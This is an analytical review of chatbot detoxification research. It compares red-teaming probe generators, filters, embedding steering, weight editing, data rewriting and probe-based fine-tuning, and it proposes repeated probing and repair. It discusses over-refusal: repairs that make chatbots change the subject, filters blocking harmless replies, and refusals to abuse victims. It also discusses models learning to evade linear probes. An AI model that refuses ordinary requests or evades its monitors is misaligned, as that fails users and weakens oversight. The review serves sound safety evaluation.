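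A second experiment compared highly inductive contexts, which had drawn unsafe replies at least half the time, with weaker ones. Each training set had the same number of contexts per category. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies among ten replies to each test context.

| Training contexts | Highly inductive test contexts | Weaker test contexts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 25.0% | 47.5% |
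| Highly inductive | 21.3% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| Weaker | 28.2% | 13.1% | 20.7% |

Both training sets helped a great deal. Training on highly inductive contexts worked better on test contexts of the same kind, and the results were nearly equal on weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that highly inductive contexts are more useful for detoxification. That holds for a test in which half the contexts are highly inductive, but a chatbot in ordinary use would receive far fewer of them. If they made up 5% of its messages, the expected rate of unsafe replies would be 13.9% with either training set.

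The same classifiers chose the contexts and scored the repaired model. This matters less than it would in reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes. Here the training replies came from a fixed template and were plainly harmless, such as an offer to discuss Hollywood, so the large fall in unsafe replies is probably real. But sharing the classifiers limits what the experiment could detect. If they miss veiled contempt, contexts that provoke it were less likely to count as highly inductive, and the repaired model could keep producing it without affecting the score. The classifiers also flag some harmless replies as unsafe, so some of the remaining flagged replies may be harmless.

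The bigger weakness is that changing the subject is safe but unhelpful. Some contexts in BAD+ concern medical questions, and at least one comes from a user who mentions suicide. A chatbot that answered this user with a remark about films would count as a success. The published results also don't show how often the repaired model changes the subject when a user says something harmless.

### Three defences against ToxicBuddy

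*Why So Toxic?* tested three defences against the probes from its generator, ToxicBuddy:

- Knowledge distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's token probabilities. BlenderBot-medium is a distilled version of BlenderBot-large, so the researchers compared the two.
- A safety filter, trained to withstand people's attempts to fool it, replaces text that it judges unsafe with a marker. The developer decides what the user sees instead.
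- SaFeRDialogues is a set of 10,000 conversations in which crowdworkers respond to an offensive remark with feedback and bring the conversation to a pleasant end. The researchers tested a version of BlenderBot-large that its developers had fine-tuned on these conversations.

The table shows how often a non-toxic probe drew a toxic reply, as a share of all pairs, for the three versions of ToxicBuddy.

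| Chatbot and defence | Basic | Trigram openings | Trained on 25 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-large, no defence | 6.67% | 9.90% | 10.57% |
| Distilled version | 3.27% | 3.97% | 4.03% |
| With SaFeRDialogues | 2.77% | 5.73% | 3.97% |
| With safety filter | 0.80% | 1.23% | 1.07% |
| DialoGPT, no defence | 8.27% | 10.70% | 10.43% |
| With safety filter | 2.93% | 3.83% | 2.90% |

The filter worked best. It removed 88% of BlenderBot-large's failures on the basic probes, but only 65% of DialoGPT's. Combining it with the distilled model lowered the failure rate to between 0.37% and 0.50%. The researchers warn that the filter greatly reduces the chatbot's usefulness because people who send harmless messages may not get a proper answer. They don't report how often this happens.

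The researchers judge that the other two defences did little damage, but give a number only for distillation. The distilled model's replies had a perplexity of 27.3, compared with 28.0 for the large model's. These values were calculated with GPT-2, so they show that the replies were about equally fluent, but not whether they were equally helpful. Distillation itself may not have caused the lower toxicity. The researchers observed that larger chatbots tended to be more vulnerable, so any smaller model might have done as well.

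The developers of the defences had not trained them on ToxicBuddy's probes, which is a useful feature that many newer tests lack. The test was still fairly easy, because nobody retrained the generator on the failures that remained after each defence.

### Steering a model at run time

More recent methods intervene at different stages, from the training data to the moment the model replies. TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias published in February 2026, adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, until the output becomes less toxic. It leaves the model's weights and the user's words unchanged.

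Perspective cannot supply a gradient, so TIDE estimates one by trial and error. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity of the text that the model produces from them. TIDE adds small random changes U₁ to U_N, generates a new text for each, and calculates

g = (1/N) Σ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] · Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the changes. It then moves the embeddings a short distance in the direction opposite to g. Suppose the original text scores 0.8, one random change lowers the score to 0.6, and another raises it to 0.9. TIDE will move towards the first change and, half as strongly, away from the second. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, and it keeps the embeddings close to the originals so that the text stays relevant. The changes are so small that converting the embeddings back into tokens returned the original prompt every time.

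Saglam and Kalogerias compared TIDE with other run-time methods, including RAD, which changes the probabilities of the next token with a trained reward model, and DeStein, which shifts the language model's internal activations. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially provocative prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating three texts per prompt.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity |
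|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| RAD, weaker setting | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, stronger setting | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

The 0.3% is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps working until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, and the evaluation counts the texts that Perspective scores above 0.5. Average toxicity is a fairer comparison, and TIDE does better than RAD on it at about the same perplexity. TIDE also does better when Detoxify scores the results instead of Perspective.

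Some of TIDE's gain may come from making many attempts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it generates 17 texts per step, and on average it needed at most about three steps on any model. The main comparison does not include the obvious alternative of generating a similar number of texts, about fifty, and keeping the least toxic one.

For a text of only 20 tokens, TIDE takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about 1 second for RAD. The delay would be hard to accept in a live chat, but a developer could run TIDE only when a first draft scores as toxic. The experiments used models without safety training, so it is unknown how much TIDE would help a current assistant, which produces toxic text much less often.

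### Removing toxic directions from the model

GLOSS, from *Projecting Out the Malice* (January 2026), tries to make a language model less toxic by editing its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token's representation separately. Each of these layers adds up many stored vectors. Deleting the 500 vectors most associated with toxicity reduced a small Qwen3 model's toxicity score by only 0.04, because the remaining vectors could combine to produce the same effect.

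GLOSS therefore removes directions instead of individual vectors. It works in three stages:

1. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and finds the main directions in which each layer's outputs differ.
2. It converts each direction into the words that it makes more likely, and scores it by how many of them are on a list of offensive words.
3. It combines the highest-scoring directions from all layers and removes them from the weights.

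Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each vector that points along it. If the toxic direction were (0.6, 0.8), the vector (2, 1) would have a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along it. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in that direction. The change is permanent and does not slow the model's replies.

The table gives average toxicity scores for Qwen3-8B without instruction training.

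| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | PolygloToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 |
| Fine-tuning on safe text | 0.415 | 0.590 | 10.73 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 |
| Self-Examination | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 |

GLOSS clearly beat both kinds of training. Removing the same number of random directions, as a control, left toxicity almost unchanged (0.462) and raised perplexity to 13.83. This is good evidence that GLOSS found directions connected with toxicity.

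GLOSS did no better overall than Self-Examination, which has the model check its own output for harm and leaves the weights unchanged. After GLOSS, the model still had more than half of its original toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, so it could still produce toxic text. GLOSS uses a list of offensive words to guide its choice of directions, so it may work less well on contempt expressed in polite language. The researchers note that another measure of toxicity could replace the list.

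Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove toxic directions at run time instead, and only from the model's final layer. Their method subtracts a chosen fraction of the toxic component. With Mistral 7B, they subtracted half, and average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 50.4% to 31.4%, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed, going from 69.6% to 70.0%. On the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, the method barely reduced toxicity, from 54.3% to 53.9%.

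Applying the correction only when a classifier predicted toxicity worked better on Mistral, with toxicity at 28.6% and perplexity at 8.6. This suggests that some of the loss in fluency came from correcting harmless text.

### Rewriting the training data

If a chatbot has copied an insult word for word, a developer can search the training data for it, as Perez and colleagues did with a joke. An insult that the model composed itself may have no single source, so the developer has to clean the data more broadly. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite toxic passages rather than delete them, since deletion would also remove the information they contain.

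Their pipeline, HSPD, instructs a language model to rewrite a toxic text without changing its meaning. A second, smaller model, trained on hateful text, runs alongside it. At each word, the program compares the two models' probabilities and suppresses the words that the hateful model favours most strongly relative to the other. It produces several versions and keeps the one with the highest value of

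0.5 × (1 − toxicity) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

For example, a rewrite with a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.775, while one with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.80. The program would keep the second, even though it is more toxic. The results show the same tradeoff. Choosing among three rewrites preserved slightly more of the meaning than taking a single one, but left the trained model slightly more toxic.

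Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four older models on rewritten hate speech, then sampled 25 continuations of each ToxiGen test prompt. For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of hatred the training data covered. On hatred towards disabled people, which the training data did not cover, it fell from 40% to 19%. (The paper's abstract gives a starting value of 42%, but the results table lists that figure for two competing methods.) Instructing the model to rewrite the text, without suppressing any words, reduced the 54% only to 48%.

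The method also made the models considerably worse in other ways. The share of distinct three-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.46 to 0.22, so its text became much more repetitive. For LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 40.9% to 38.6%. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have become more conservative and formulaic.

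The paper presents the method as a way to remove toxicity at its source. Testing that claim would require training one model from scratch on the original data and another on the rewritten data, but all four models in the experiment had already learned from uncleaned web text. The experiment does show that further training on rewritten text makes an existing model less toxic.

### Training against a linear probe

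A developer can also use a model's internal activations to choose which replies to train it on. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic replies from the activations of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, before any safety training.

The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers used the linear probe to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and used these as preference pairs for DPO. For comparison, they chose pairs with an ordinary text classifier, and with the averaged scores of ten linear probes. Before training, 23% of the model's replies to 100 test comments were toxic.

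| Judge that chose the pairs | Toxic replies | AUC of unused linear probes | AUC of retrained linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One linear probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten linear probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier had an advantage because it also scored the final replies. With only 100 test comments, the differences between 11%, 14% and 15% could easily be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz did not expect linear probes to do best on toxicity, which is usually visible in the text. They used toxicity as a trial for behaviours such as deception, which a reader may not see.

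The researchers' main concern was that the model would learn to evade the linear probes instead of becoming less toxic. The AUC columns address this by giving the chance that a linear probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had kept some linear probes out of training and fitted others afterwards. Both kinds still detected toxic replies well, and better than after training with the text classifier. These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single training run, and a successful repair leaves few toxic replies for measuring AUC.

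Using the linear probe's score as a penalty during fine-tuning worked less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the model's toxicity from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty still raised it to 35%.

### Repeated probing and repair

The main tests of all five recent methods used fixed sets of prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias, *Projecting Out the Malice* and Singh and colleagues relied largely or entirely on RealToxicityPrompts and similar collections. Shao and colleagues used ToxiGen, which a language model had written years earlier for other models. Wehner and Fritz used comments from news sites. None of these tests used a generator to search for the repaired model's remaining weaknesses.

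Such a search matters because a repair can work on the old probes and leave most of the problem in place. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Perez and colleagues, 78% of one generator's questions contained the word "invisible", and about 40% of its questions drew offensive replies. If questions with and without the word drew offensive replies equally often, teaching the chatbot to handle only the "invisible" questions would cut the rate on the same set from 40% to about 9%. The chatbot's other weaknesses would remain, and a newly trained generator might soon find one that worked just as well.

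A developer can therefore alternate between probing and repair:

1. Probe the current model and remove false alarms and near-copies.
2. Set aside whole groups of related probes for testing, and repair the model with the rest.
3. Test the repaired model on the groups that were set aside.
4. Train or run the generator again on the repaired model, with the same number of attempts as before.
5. Add the new failures to the old ones and repeat.

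Keeping the old failures in the training data makes later repairs less likely to undo earlier ones. The result of step 4 is the most informative because it shows whether failures have become harder to find. If 10,000 attempts found 400 distinct failures before the repair and 350 afterwards, the repair achieved little, even if every old probe now gets a polite reply.

There is little published evidence on repeatedly probing and repairing a chatbot, especially for insults and threats. Zhang and colleagues repeated their probe generation three times, but did not repair the chatbot between rounds. The closest results are Tava's, for harmful requests, where a defender trained on successful attacks did not keep up with an attacker that was also learning. A chatbot's developer might do better with more varied probes or longer training, but there is little basis for assuming that a few rounds are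 enough.

### Checking that a repair is real

The most direct check is to test the repaired model with probes from a generator that was not used in the repair. This generator should use a different method as well as different random seeds, since two copies of one generator may produce similar probes. For example, if the repair used reverse generation, the test could use evolutionary search. The developer should also run the test generator on the original model with the same number of attempts, because a weak generator will make any repair look successful.

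A different classifier should score the replies, and it should be unlikely to make the same mistakes. *Why So Toxic?* found that Perspective and ToxicBert, the Detoxify model, gave the same label to 96% of texts. The two may well share mistakes, since both reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. A classifier built for dialogue agreed with Perspective on only 79% of texts. None of the three was reliable enough to use alone. By the researchers' own labels, only 53% of the texts that Perspective flagged were toxic. The dialogue classifier's flags were correct 78% of the time, but it found just 27% of the toxic texts. People should therefore read a sample of replies from before and after the repair, without knowing which are which.

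Perplexity is a poor measure of whether the chatbot is still helpful, because an evasive reply can be fluent. General-knowledge tests are also insufficient, since a model can keep its knowledge and still change the subject when a conversation becomes awkward. A better test is to show people ordinary messages with replies from the chatbot before and after the repair, and have them choose the more useful reply. Some of the messages should be on difficult subjects, such as illness, grief or politics, where the repair is most likely to have made the chatbot evasive.

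Developers need to count separately how often the chatbot answers harmless questions with a refusal, a canned reply or a change of subject. Even a low rate can outweigh the benefit of fewer toxic replies. Suppose that 0.2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and that a filter catches 80% of them but also blocks 2% of harmless replies. In a million replies, it would block 1,600 toxic ones and almost 20,000 harmless ones, or about twelve harmless replies for every toxic one. A developer may accept that for a children's chatbot but not for one that answers medical questions.

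The tester should also fill message templates with the names of different groups of people and compare how often the chatbot answers properly for each group. If the classifier wrongly flags mentions of a minority, as Perspective has done, a developer who trains on its labels may teach the chatbot to change the subject when users say they belong to that minority. The test should include people describing abuse they have received, because a repaired chatbot may react to the words they quote and refuse to help them.
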